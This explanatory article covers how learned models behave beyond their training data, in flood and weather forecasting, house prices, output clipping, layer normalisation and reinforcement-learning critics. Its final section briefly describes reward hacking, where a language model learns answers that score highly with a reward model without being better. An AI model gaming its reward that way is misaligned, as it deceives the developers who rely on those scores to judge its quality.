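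In the three catchments with the highest flows, the 300-year storm brought 39 per cent more rain than the 50-year storm. The LSTM's predicted flow rose by 6 per cent and the hybrid's by 51 per cent. Hydrologists usually expect the share of rain that runs off to rise in larger storms, or at least not to fall, because more of the ground is already saturated. Only the hybrid's prediction fits this expectation.

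The hybrid's highest prediction was 144 mm per day, still below the recorded 183. The hybrid was also slightly less accurate than the LSTM on real data from the test years, including the 201 days whose rain the team later changed. Choosing a model by ordinary accuracy would therefore have meant choosing the LSTM, which responded less plausibly to extreme storms.

Nobody knows how much water the synthetic storms would have produced, and the hybrid provides only a comparison. The experiment therefore shows that the LSTM's response is implausible but doesn't measure its error. The team also changed only the rain, not temperature or sunshine, and used rainfall for single weather stations although the models were trained on catchment averages.

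The experiment tests only the response to new inputs, as in covariate shift. In a real catchment, a storm of this size could also bring a regime shift if surface runoff took over from flow through the ground. The experiment has no true flows for comparison, so it cannot determine how much of the LSTM's error would come from that change.

### Storms ten times larger

*HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests flood models against physical laws that hold even when the exact flow is unknown. The benchmark generates artificial weather for an invented catchment, changes one thing at a time and checks whether the model responds within physical limits. One of the models tested was a released LSTM from the same family as a global flood-forecasting system published in 2024.

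In the extreme-rain test, the benchmark multiplied the largest storm in the record by up to ten. This added 526 mm of rain, and the LSTM predicted that 35 mm of it, or 7 per cent, would reach the river. The catchment's soil can hold at most 320 mm, so even if it had been completely dry, about 206 mm would have been left to run off or evaporate. A simple model that conserves water exactly predicted that between 56 and 100 per cent of the added rain would reach the river, depending on the weather generated.

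For comparison, Li and colleagues built a deliberately faulty model that caps runoff at 25 mm per day. It returned between 1 and 22 per cent of the added rain as runoff, so the LSTM's 7 per cent is consistent with a ceiling like the one in the Swiss study. They did not examine the LSTM's gates or calculate its ceiling. Another learned model, built around the same kind of physical water stores as the Swiss hybrid, passed the extreme-rain test.

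The LSTM's predictions also flattened out in dry conditions. During two years without rain, it predicted a nearly constant flow of 0.3 mm per day, although a real river's flow would gradually decline. It failed six of the 11 tests that could be applied to it, but passed others, such as producing more runoff when the ground was already wet.

These results apply to the LSTM as the benchmark ran it, not to the full forecasting system. The artificial weather did not include all the inputs the LSTM needed, so the team estimated some of the missing ones and set some of the catchment's characteristics to their training averages.

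This also makes the type of shift uncertain. The larger storms are a covariate shift within the invented catchment, because its water follows the same rules throughout. But the invented catchment may respond to rain differently from the real ones the LSTM learned from, which would be a change in the rules. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot always separate a violation of physics from the effect of unfamiliar data. The 206 mm of water that the soil could not hold is stronger evidence of a violation, because that water has to go somewhere in any catchment with that soil.

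Across all applicable tests, the seven AI-based models passed 74 per cent and the 22 conventional models passed 76 per cent, so the benchmark does not show that learned models are less physical in general. But the tests range from snowmelt to irrigation, so the similar totals do not show how the two groups compare on extreme rain.

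## Forecasting systems observed when records and markets broke

Researchers can choose and repeat the new conditions in a simulation, but the events that a forecasting system predicts in daily use happen only once, and nobody knows the outcome in advance. Most of the evidence on how well such systems handle new conditions comes from weather models, because thousands of local temperature and wind records are broken every year.

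### AI weather models on record-breaking days

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested three neural networks: GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei and FuXi from a team in Shanghai. All three learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. Each takes the current state of the atmosphere, predicts the state a few hours later, and uses that prediction as its next input until it reaches the required date. The paper compared them with HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which solves equations for the motion of the atmosphere.

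ERA5 divides the land outside Antarctica into 244,450 grid cells, each up to about 28 km wide. For every cell and calendar month, the team found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind between 1979 and 2017. Any value beyond these in the test years, 2018 and 2020, counted as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These came from far fewer separate weather events, since one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells.

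Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times (the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it describes). All three AI models did better than HRES on wind. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the smallest errors at almost every lead time.

The AI forecasts were generally too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken, while HRES's errors grew much less. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a soft ceiling near the most extreme value in the training data. A model that could never predict more than 40 °C would show the same pattern, missing 41 °C by 1 degree and 43 °C by 3. In KIT's *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke attributes the errors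 to neural networks' difficulty in extrapolating. The evidence for this ceiling is less direct than for the flood models, whose ceilings researchers calculated from the weights.

The AI models also predicted too few records. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) counted them in two-day forecasts for 2020, using a coarser grid and records from 1979 to 2019.

| | Heat records | Cold records | Wind records |
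|---|---|---|---|
| ERA5 | 7,754 | 1,084 | 2,676 |
| GraphCast | 3,888 | 562 | 1,210 |
| Pangu-Weather | 4,728 | 561 | 1,344 |
| FuXi | 4,616 | 694 | 1,096 |
| HRES | 5,489 | 1,066 | 4,438 |

The AI models predicted between 41 and 64 per cent as many records as ERA5 contains. In FuXi's ten-day forecasts, only 19 cold records and 38 wind records remained.

The April study also offers evidence against a pure extrapolation failure. Because ECMWF's live data differ slightly from ERA5, Zhang and colleagues also tested an operational version of GraphCast that its developers had adjusted to live data from 2016 to 2021. Those years include the test year, 2020, yet this version underpredicted records in the same way. Its errors must have some cause besides a lack of such weather in the training data.

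### Why a forecast of the average underpredicts records

Several replies published in October 2026 start from how such models learn. Training on squared error rewards a model for predicting the average of the outcomes that are still possible. Van Velthoven and colleagues show that a forecast of this average must underpredict events that a researcher selects for being extreme.

Suppose the temperature two days ahead is equally likely to be 37, 39, 41 or 43 °C, and the local record is 40 °C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average, 40 °C. Over many such days its errors cancel out, because it is 1 or 3 degrees too high as often as it is too low by the same amounts.

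A researcher now keeps only the days that broke the record. Their temperatures, 41 and 43 °C, average 42 °C, so the forecast looks 2 degrees too low. If the researcher keeps only days more than 2 degrees above the record, the forecast looks 3 degrees too low. The forecast has not changed, but the researcher has removed the days on which it was too high. The forecast also never exceeds 40 °C, so it predicts no records even though half the days break one.

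A model with a ceiling at 40 °C would make exactly the same errors. It would differ from a model that extrapolated perfectly on a day when 42, 44, 46 and 48 °C were equally likely. The model with the ceiling would still forecast 40 °C, while the perfect one would forecast 45 °C. But even the perfect model would look too low if only the days above 43 °C were counted, because those days would average 46 °C, 1 degree more than its forecast.

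Let μ be the average outcome given everything the forecaster knows, and let u be a threshold with some possible outcomes on each side. If the forecaster's information is fixed, the average of the outcomes above u is always greater than μ, and it never falls as u rises. Real error curves combine many places and dates, so this argument proves only that growing underprediction can occur without a ceiling.

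Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) add in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that HRES is a single simulation of what might happen, not an average. They therefore consider it unfair to compare HRES's errors on record days with those of models trained to predict the average.

However, this does not fully explain why HRES did better. Suppose a simulation picks one of the first four temperatures at random. On record days its forecasts also average 40 °C, which is 2 degrees too low, but their root-mean-square error is 3.2 degrees, compared with 2.2 for the forecast of the average. A single simulation with no better information should therefore do worse on record days. Averaging should also matter most at long lead times, when many outcomes are still possible, but Zhang and colleagues found the largest gap at short ones. HRES must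 have had some other advantage, such as better information, a tendency to predict extremes too often, or a more favourable choice of reference data.

### Misses and false alarms

There is evidence that HRES predicts heat records too often. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the lead author of the April study, compared HRES with three AI models for 2022. Across lead times of one to ten days, HRES predicted 1.52 heat records for every one that occurred. It missed 47 per cent of the actual records, and 65 per cent of the records it predicted did not happen. The AI models predicted between 0.37 and 0.60 records for every actual one and missed 70 to 82 per cent of the actual records. HRES predicted about the right number of cold and wind records, so overprediction is a less likely explanation there.

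HRES generally did best when the team scored only the days with records, as in the April study. This method ignores false alarms. When the score counted them, the AI models usually did better than HRES at longer lead times. But that score can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss, which favours forecasts that are cautious about predicting records. A city deciding whether to open cooling centres might want misses penalised more heavily than false alarms.

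The team also measured how informative the forecasts were separately from how well their values matched the outcomes. A forecast that is always 3 degrees too low is very informative, because anyone who knows about the error can correct it. All the models were about equally informative on extremes, with Pangu-Weather slightly behind. An earlier study, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026), found that AI forecasts were usually more informative than HRES, even at record thresholds. Both studies corrected the forecasts using the same data on which they scored them, so the results show the best a correction could achieve.

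In the April study, Zhang and colleagues scored days with records and also measured how many predicted records were real and how many real records the models predicted. HRES did better on these measures too. However, the study used different reference data for HRES and the main AI models.

### How the reference data can reverse the ranking

No instrument measures the temperature of a whole grid cell, so researchers compare forecasts with an estimate, such as ERA5 or HRES-fc0, the conditions from which each HRES forecast starts. If ERA5 gives 41 °C for an afternoon and HRES-fc0 gives 39.5 °C, a forecast of 39.5 °C has no error when compared with HRES-fc0 but is 1.5 °C too low when compared with ERA5.

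Zhang and colleagues followed common practice by comparing the main AI models against ERA5, and HRES against HRES-fc0. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 with the same forecasts and selected records, changing only the reference. The table gives root-mean-square errors for forecasts two days ahead, in degrees for heat and metres per second for wind.

| Model | Heat, ERA5 | Heat, HRES-fc0 | Wind, ERA5 | Wind, HRES-fc0 |
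|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For heat records, HRES is the worst model when scored against ERA5 and the best when scored against HRES-fc0. The ranking for cold records changes in the same way. For wind records, HRES is the best against both, so the April result is more robust for wind.

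Zhang and colleagues had also compared HRES and the operational AI models against a single reference, HRES-fc0, and HRES still performed better. This removed the mismatch, but HRES-fc0 is the reference most closely related to HRES. Neither ERA5 nor HRES-fc0 is simply correct, and they often disagree about whether a record occurred. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0, but only 317,268 were in both.

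### AI ensembles on the same kind of test

GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi each give a single forecast. The researcher Leonardo Olivetti calls them an older generation in Tandon (2026), *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*. Many newer AI models produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible outcomes. In the four-temperature example, half the members of an ideal ensemble would be above 40 °C, giving a 50 per cent chance of a record even though the ensemble's average is 40 °C.

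Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in 2022, using records from 1979 to 2021. They scored the forecasts for every day, including days without a record, on how much probability they gave to values beyond the record. Measured against ERA5, the AI ensembles scored 18 to 34 per cent better than the physics ensemble on heat two days ahead, and 34 to 41 per cent better on cold. On wind, three AI ensembles were 16 to 19 per cent better, but the fourth, a small version of Google DeepMind's GenCast, was 29 per cent worse. At ten days, the AI ensembles' advantage on heat was 2 to 10 per cent.

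The team then moved the threshold further beyond the record, measuring the distance in standard deviations of each cell's yearly extremes for that month. At two standard deviations, the AI ensembles' advantage on two-day heat forecasts rose to between 55 and 62 per cent. Much of that advantage comes from days without such extreme heat, so it is weaker evidence against a ceiling than it looks. The physics ensemble gave such heat about eight times as much probability as its observed frequency justified. Only 28 cases, each a single cell at a single time, were that hot. On those cases, WeatherNext 2, another Google model, scored 18 per cent worse than the physics ensemble, although scoring only such cases again leaves out false alarms.

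Cold extremes give better evidence that an AI model can predict values far beyond local records. In the 203 cold cases at the same distance beyond the local record, all four AI ensembles had smaller errors than the physics ensemble. WeatherNext 2's score was about half the physics ensemble's (lower is better). In ten-day wind forecasts, two of the AI ensembles lost their advantage at that distance.

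Wessel and colleagues studied only heat, comparing WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast with the physics ensemble. When scored against HRES-fc0, WeatherNext 2 was 24 per cent better than the physics ensemble at forecasting the probability of a record three days ahead, and GenCast was 21 per cent better. Between 39 and 45 per cent of records were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21 per cent for GenCast. On 19 July 2022, London was hotter than any member of the physics ensemble had forecast even 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

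A physics-based model has no training range in the usual sense, so its misses show that a large error on a record day is not always an extrapolation failure. A simple statistical correction, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, cut the physics ensemble's share of complete misses to between 9 and 16 per cent. However, the corrected ensemble still scored worse than the AI models across all days.

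The choice of reference affects these results too. Against ERA5, the AI models in Wessel and colleagues' study lost much of their advantage, and the physics ensemble gave better record probabilities at some hours. Against HRES-fc0, three of the four AI ensembles in Van Velthoven and colleagues' study were generally worse on heat just beyond the record, though most did better further out. Readings from 5,778 weather stations are a more independent check, although both references also use station data. At these stations, WeatherNext 2's record probabilities were 10 per cent better than the physics ensemble's at three days and 19 per cent better at three and a half days.

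Wind remains the weaker area for AI models. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) that the model behind WeatherNext 2 located about 90 per cent of 41 tropical cyclones in 2025 more accurately than the physics ensemble. But it underestimated their strongest winds, as did GenCast. Poor extrapolation is only one possible reason, since both models trained on ERA5, which itself underestimates cyclone winds.

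The October studies show that AI ensembles can match or beat a leading physics-based ensemble on local heat records. AI models could still have an extrapolation problem, and Wessel and colleagues say explicitly that their results do not rule one out. The April study shows that three widely used single forecasts are too mild on record days, which matters to anyone who issues warnings directly from them, but it does not establish that a ceiling is the cause. *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (Dumé, 2026) reports that in June the April team was also testing ensembles and expected similar limits.

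### A local record may be familiar elsewhere

The dispute depends on treating a local record as a point outside the training range. Zhang and colleagues justify this with the box definition, which counts a point as outside if even one variable falls outside its past range. They treat the temperature in each grid cell as a separate variable, so 40 °C in London is outside the box if London has never been that hot.

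But these are global models, trained on weather from every region. Temperatures of 40 °C are common in the Sahara, and a model may apply what it learned there to London. Zhang and colleagues mention a possible example from earlier research, in which GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, perhaps because similar weather had occurred elsewhere. The combination of 40 °C with London's latitude and surroundings may still be new to the model, though.

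A record outcome also does not by itself show that a model extrapolated, because extrapolation concerns the input. The input to a two-day forecast is the atmosphere two days earlier, which may contain nothing unusual. Conversely, Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that an unfamiliar state of the atmosphere need not break any record.

Wessel and colleagues counted any temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum as a record, but WeatherNext 2 was trained on data up to 2021. Some of the 2022 records may therefore have been lower than temperatures in its training data for the same place.

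### Zillow's house-price forecasts in 2021

Buyers and sellers can change their behaviour at any time, whereas the laws of physics stay the same during a heatwave. Zillow, a US property website, ran a business called Zillow Offers that bought homes, made light repairs and resold them. To avoid losses, it had to forecast what each home would sell for several months later.

On 2 November 2021, Zillow announced with its third-quarter results that it was closing its home-buying business. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that house prices were far less predictable than the company had expected. Zillow reduced the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had bought them for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter.

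In June 2021, Zillow announced that a neural network now produced the Zestimate, its published estimate of a home's current value. Earlier that year, it had begun using the Zestimate as its opening cash offer for some homes. But Zillow also had to forecast what a home would sell for later. If a home is worth $400,000 and Zillow expects it to sell for $420,000 in five months, the purchase can lose money if the forecast is too high, even if the $400,000 estimate is exactly right. When Zillow announced the closure of its home-buying business, it blamed its forecasts of future prices and did not name the neural network as the cause.

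The public record shows that Zillow's forecasts missed a change in the market, but it does not show an extrapolation failure. An outsider would need the model's inputs and training data to check whether the conditions of 2021 were outside its training range. The losses could also have come from a regime shift, in which familiar inputs no longer led to the same prices, or from ordinary uncertainty that the company had underestimated. Zillow's CEO, Rich Barton, told investors that the forecasts had missed in both directions at different times. A ceiling on predicted prices would explain only the forecasts that were too low, and Zillow's losses came from forecasts that were too high.

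### Separating the causes of a missed forecast

Observing a system in use measures the errors its users face, including those caused by imperfect data and by corrections applied to the model's output. It can also show which of two systems did better on the same events, if the score and the reference data suit both. But it cannot easily show why a forecast failed, because several things usually change at once. A record heatwave, for example, may bring unfamiliar inputs, greater uncertainty and larger errors in the reference data.

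Retraining can isolate one of these causes, the lack of similar events in the training data. Researchers remove a type of event from the training data, train the model again and compare the two versions on the same events, using the same reference data. The difference between the versions measures the effect of the missing examples. Wessel and colleagues recommend such experiments. Zhang and colleagues cite one on FourCastNet, an earlier AI weather model, which predicted tropical cyclones much better when its training data included them. Outsiders cannot run a similar test on Zillow's price forecasts without its model and data.

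## Clipping and bounding the output

A team that cannot retrain its model can still limit what the model returns. Output clipping replaces any prediction beyond a set limit by that limit. For a prediction f, a lower limit L and an upper limit U, the result is

clip(f) = min(U, max(L, f)).

With limits of 0 and 100, clipping changes a prediction of 130 to 100 and one of −7 to 0, and leaves one of 64 unchanged.

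### When clipping cannot make a prediction worse

If the true value lies within the limits, clipping never increases the error. Tepakbong, Zhou and Zhou (2025), in *Super-fast rates of convergence for Neural Networks Classifiers*, give a short proof for limits of −D and D, and it works for any other pair. Let y be the true value. Clipping leaves y unchanged, because y is already within the limits, and clipping two numbers never moves them further apart. Therefore

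|clip(f) − y| = |clip(f) − clip(y)| ≤ |f − y|.

If the true value lies between the limits L and U, clipping the prediction to that range keeps the error to at most U − L. This bound is useful only if the limits are close together. For example, the winter records give limits of 40 and 100 units. True demand on the 30 °C day is 80, which is within those limits, but the clipped forecast is 40, which is 40 units too low.

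The guarantee no longer holds when the true value lies beyond a limit. If y is above U, every clipped prediction is too low by at least y − U. Suppose demand keeps following the winter line below freezing, so that the town uses 140 units at −10 °C. A ReLU network that continues the line correctly forecasts 140, but clipping lowers the forecast to 100, which is 40 units too low. On that day, clipping would worsen any forecast between 100 and 180, and would help only if the forecast were above 180 or below 40.

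### Limits from physics and limits from past data

The analyst could instead use only a lower limit of zero, because buildings cannot use negative energy. The table compares the two choices.

| Temperature | True demand | Raw forecast | At least 0 | Between 40 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 °C | 140 | 140 | 140 | 100 |
| 20 °C | 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 25 °C | 55 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 30 °C | 80 | −20 | 0 | 40 |

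The limit of zero never makes the forecast worse, but at 30 °C it reduces the error only from 100 units to 80. The limits from the winter records help much more on the warm days, but they make the forecast for the cold day much worse.

Zero is a safe lower limit for a building's energy use because no change in weather, prices or technology can make that use negative. The same is true of the amount of water vapour in the air, whatever the climate. But the limit depends on what the output measures. If the town's buildings have solar panels, the net energy they draw from the grid can be negative on a sunny day.

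Setting an output limit from past data means assuming that future values will stay within the old range, which is least likely when extrapolation is needed. Random forests always have limits of this kind, and the Swiss flood model had a ceiling well below floods in its training data.

### What clipping removes

The guarantee applies to each prediction separately, not to their total. Suppose two parcels of very dry air each contain 0.1 grams of water vapour, and a network predicts −0.3 grams for one and 0.5 for the other. The predicted total of 0.2 grams is correct. Clipping negative predictions to zero improves the first prediction but raises the total to 0.5 grams. A climate model that used the clipped predictions would gain 0.3 grams of water with no physical source.

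Collecting more data does not remove this kind of bias. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) analyses a similar case in language model training, where developers clip a penalty that discourages the model from drifting from its starting version. Clipping changes the objective, and the size of the change depends on how much the clip cuts off on average.

Clipping also erases differences between forecasts. The raw forecasts for 20, 25 and 30 °C are 20, 0 and −20, but after clipping all three are 40. *GRRM* (2026) describes how a similar loss of information can stall training in translation models that learn from a scoring model. Training compares each candidate translation's score with the others in its group, but the scoring model often gives several candidates the maximum score. If every candidate in a group gets the maximum, the translation model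 learns nothing from that group.

Clipping the output during training can also make the gradient disappear. Suppose a half-trained network predicts 130 units for a day when demand was 90, and the prediction is clipped to 100 before the error is measured. A small change in the weights might lower the raw prediction to 129, but the clipped value would still be 100. The error would not change, so the gradient would be zero and gradient descent could not use this example to improve the weights. Training on the raw output and clipping only afterwards avoids this problem.

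In daily use, the most serious loss is the alarm that an absurd forecast such as −20 units would raise.

### What a log of the raw output recovers

An analyst who stores each raw forecast next to the clipped one can still see when the model's output went outside the limits, and can track the clipping rate, which is the share of forecasts that hit a limit. For the straight-line heating model, this rate would be close to zero in a normal winter and 100 per cent in a week when every day was above 15 °C. The raw values also show how far each forecast was beyond the limit, so −20 can still be told apart from 20.

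The right answer cannot be recovered from the log. In the heating example, the raw forecasts even put the warm days in the wrong order, with the lowest forecast for the day of highest demand.

The clipping rate also misses errors within the limits, such as those in the forecasts for the newly insulated houses. It is useless for a random forest if the limits come from the training outputs, because the forest's predictions can never exceed them and the rate would stay at zero through any heatwave.

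### How layer normalisation limits a network

Designers can also build a bound into the network. One way is to pass the final output through a sigmoid and scale it to a chosen range, which sets limits in advance as clipping does. Layer normalisation works less directly, by subtracting the mean of a layer's values from each one and dividing by their standard deviation. The values 1, 2 and 3 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000. If an input far from the training data makes all the values in a layer grow in proportion, normalisation removes that growth.

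For a network whose weights are already fixed, a bound takes one line to prove. Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, consider a network that normalises its last hidden layer, applies ReLU and takes a weighted sum. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the sum of products of two lists of numbers is at most the product of their lengths, where a list's length is the square root of its sum of squares. After standard normalisation, a layer of m values has length √m, and ReLU cannot make it longer. If w is the list of output weights, then for every input

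|f(x)| ≤ √m · ‖w‖.

With 256 units and output weights of length 2, the output cannot exceed 32. Ball and colleagues give the bound as ‖w‖ alone, which is correct only if the normalised layer has length 1.

This bound grows with the size of the weights, and fitting the training data does not by itself keep the weights small. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) show in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that, for some networks with layer normalisation, the best-fitting weights can be chosen to make outputs away from the training data arbitrarily large. Any general guarantee must therefore account for which weights training finds.

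### The theorem for very wide networks

Ziomek and colleagues use the neural tangent kernel (NTK) to study an infinitely wide, fully connected network trained by gradient descent until it fits the data. Without layer normalisation, there are finite training sets for which the network's output, averaged over the random starting weights, grows without limit. Adding a single layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps this average bounded for every training set. The result covers ReLU, and an extended version covers GELU and Swish.

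The normalisation changes the network's kernel, K(x, x′), so that K(x, x) never exceeds some constant C. In an ordinary ReLU network, K(x, x) grows roughly with the square of the distance of x from the origin.

The reason is easiest to see if the normalisation comes directly after the first layer of weights. The kernel then depends only on a measure of similarity between the two inputs. With a single input and a bias setting of 1, this measure is

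(x·x′ + 1) / √((x² + 1)(x′² + 1)).

The similarity between x′ = 1 and x = 10 is 0.774. At x = 100 it is 0.714, and it never falls below 0.707, however large x becomes. The network therefore barely distinguishes between distant inputs in the same direction, and its prediction saturates.

The bound on the output follows from the NTK formula for the trained network, f(x) = k(x) · H⁻¹ · y, where k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the n training inputs, H holds those between the training inputs themselves, and y lists the training outputs. By Cauchy–Schwarz, K(x, x′)² is at most K(x, x) · K(x′, x′), so no kernel value exceeds C in size and k(x) has length at most √n · C. If Y is the largest training output in absolute value, y has length at most √n · Y. Multiplying by H⁻¹ makes a list at most 1/λ times as long, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of H and the theorem assumes that it is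 positive. Together these give

|f(x)| ≤ √n · C · (1/λ) · √n · Y = n · C · Y / λ.

The paper's formula, n · √(C · Y / λ), fails for a single training example. If C and λ are both 1 and the training output is 4, the trained network returns 4 at the training input. The paper's formula gives a maximum of 2, while the derivation above gives 4. The error is in the proof sketch, which multiplies √(nC), √(nY) and √(1/λ). The two lengths should be √n · C and √n · Y, and the last factor should be 1/λ. The error does not affect the conclusion that a bound exists.

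A different use of Cauchy–Schwarz gives a tighter bound. In the NTK setting, training selects the function with the smallest sum of squared coefficients among those that fit the data, and that sum is at most n · Y² / λ. The features that the coefficients multiply form a vector whose Euclidean length is at most √C at any input. The output is therefore at most Y · √(nC/λ) in absolute value.

Even this bound can be very loose. With 16 winter days, a largest demand of 100 units, C = 1 and λ = 0.01, it allows forecasts of up to 4,000 units, and the weaker bound allows 160,000. The smallest eigenvalue is often tiny when training inputs are close together, which makes both bounds larger. Ziomek and colleagues describe their result as a "certificate of safety" for critical tasks, but an engineer can't use a theorem about the average of infinitely wide networks, with a bound this loose, to check that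 a voltage stays below the level that damages a robot arm.

### Tests on proteins and faces

Ziomek and colleagues also trained ordinary two-layer ReLU networks, with 128 units per layer, on points from a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. The networks without normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data, while the outputs of those with normalisation soon levelled off. It made little difference where in the network the normalisation was. Continuing the trend is correct for the straight line, so the networks without normalisation extrapolated it better.

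A test on real data used 45,730 protein structures. The models used nine physical and chemical properties to predict a measure of the distances between atoms. The team trained them on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and tested them on larger ones.

| Model | R², smaller proteins | R², larger proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Network with layer normalisation | 0.59–0.60 | 0.50 |
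| Ordinary network | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| XGBoost | 0.61 | 0.27 |

The models were almost equally accurate within the training range, so ordinary validation would not have revealed the difference. The ordinary network made more extreme predictions for large proteins, which explains part of its higher error. But a limited output cannot fully explain the normalised network's success, because XGBoost's predictions also flatten out beyond the data and it had the lowest score. The level at which a prediction settles also matters. The team did not report a comparison with an ordinary network with clipped output, so we can't tell whether normalisation does better than clipping.

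In a second test, networks estimated people's ages from photographs. The training images were labelled White, Black, Asian or Indian, and the test images were labelled Others. Networks with normalisation before the first hidden layer reached an R² of 0.47 on the test images, and those with normalisation before every hidden layer reached 0.42. Networks without normalisation did clearly worse, although all the designs performed about equally well on the groups in the training data. The test images had unfamiliar patterns but not necessarily values outside the training range, so the theorem about distant inputs may not explain this result.

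The team states that a bounded prediction need not be correct and that layer normalisation does not solve extrapolation. Layer normalisation reduced the error on the protein data but left half of the variation among large proteins unexplained. On the unfamiliar faces, it left more than half of the variation unexplained.

### Runaway value estimates in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent such as a simulated robot learns from rewards, and an unbounded extrapolation can reinforce itself. Many methods train a network called a critic to estimate the value of each action, meaning the total reward that will follow it, with later rewards counting for less. The critic's training target is the immediate reward plus its own discounted estimate of the next action's value. If the next action is unlike any in the data, the critic's extrapolation becomes part of the target.

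Suppose the reward is always zero and the discount factor is 0.99 per step. If straight-line extrapolation makes an untried action look 10 per cent better than a familiar one, each round of training multiplies the estimate by 0.99 × 1.1, or 1.089. After 100 rounds the estimate is about 5,000 times as large, although the agent has received no reward.

*Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) traces the growth of Q-value estimates to the kernel of ReLU networks. The kernel value between a training point and an extreme point is larger than the value between the training point and its neighbours. Raising the estimate for a familiar action therefore raises the estimates for extreme actions even more, and the agent then prefers those actions. The paper proposes normalisation to correct this.

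Ball and colleagues applied layer normalisation to the critic in agents that learned from both old records and new trials. This stopped the critic's value estimates from diverging and greatly improved learning. If the critic still overrated an untried action despite the bound, the agent could try the action and correct the estimate using the lower reward it received.

Offline agents learn only from a fixed set of records, so they cannot make such corrections. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) tested which actions a critic rates highest after this kind of training. In the records of a simulated hopping robot, the average action was 62 per cent of the maximum size. The actions with the highest estimated value were at 95 per cent without layer normalisation and 94 per cent with it. On three other datasets, the figure was 98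 or 99 per cent with or without normalisation. Normalisation limited the estimated values, but the actions rated highest were still close to the maximum size. The experiment did not measure how good these actions were, but the records give little reason to prefer them.

The paper's own method lowers the critic's value estimates for actions outside the data. It combines layer normalisation with larger rewards so that the network treats unfamiliar actions as less similar to familiar ones. It also trains the critic to give very low values to actions far beyond what the robot can perform. The resulting agents matched or beat earlier methods on a range of tasks.

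Lower estimates are not necessarily more accurate. In the paper's example, the true function keeps rising outside the data, so a prediction that falls there has the wrong shape. The prediction still helps an offline agent by steering it towards actions supported by evidence.

Normalisation can also reduce reward. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, trained very wide critics for a simulated two-legged walker, with and without layer normalisation, in 32 pairs of runs. An automatic guard that stopped any run whose critic diverged ended 17 of the runs without normalisation and none of the runs with it. In the other 15 pairs, the median reward was 84.8 with normalisation and 251.7 without. This comparison leaves out every pair in which the critic without normalisation diverged, so it does not show which design is better overall.

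The same experiments support logging raw outputs. After 15,000 of 80,000 steps, the estimates in runs that would later diverge were typically less than a hundredth of the level at which the guard stopped them, but they were already growing faster than those in the other runs. Stopping the fastest-growing runs at that point saved 9.9 per cent of the computing time for the walker, even though it also ended some runs that would have survived.

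### Bounded rewards for language models

Developers can limit the reward itself as well as the critic's estimate of it. Early systems that learned to play many Atari games clipped every reward to a fixed range so that the same training settings would work for all the games. van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) warn in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that clipping can lead the system to behave in a qualitatively different way. If one target in a game is worth 10 points and another 200, a limit of 1 gives the system the same reward for hitting either.

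Language models are often trained using a reward model, a network that scores answers and is itself trained on human comparisons. As the language model changes, its answers become less like those in the reward model's training data, so the scores rely increasingly on extrapolation. Reward hacking occurs when the language model learns to produce answers that score highly without being better.

Bounding a reward model's scores does not correct a wrong ranking. Suppose a bad answer scores 9 and a good one scores 4. A sigmoid turns these into 0.9999 and 0.982, so the bad answer still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from 5 to 0.018. A ceiling of 3 makes the scores equal. The sigmoid therefore weakens the language model's incentive to produce the bad answer and the ceiling removes it, but neither trains the model to prefer the good one.

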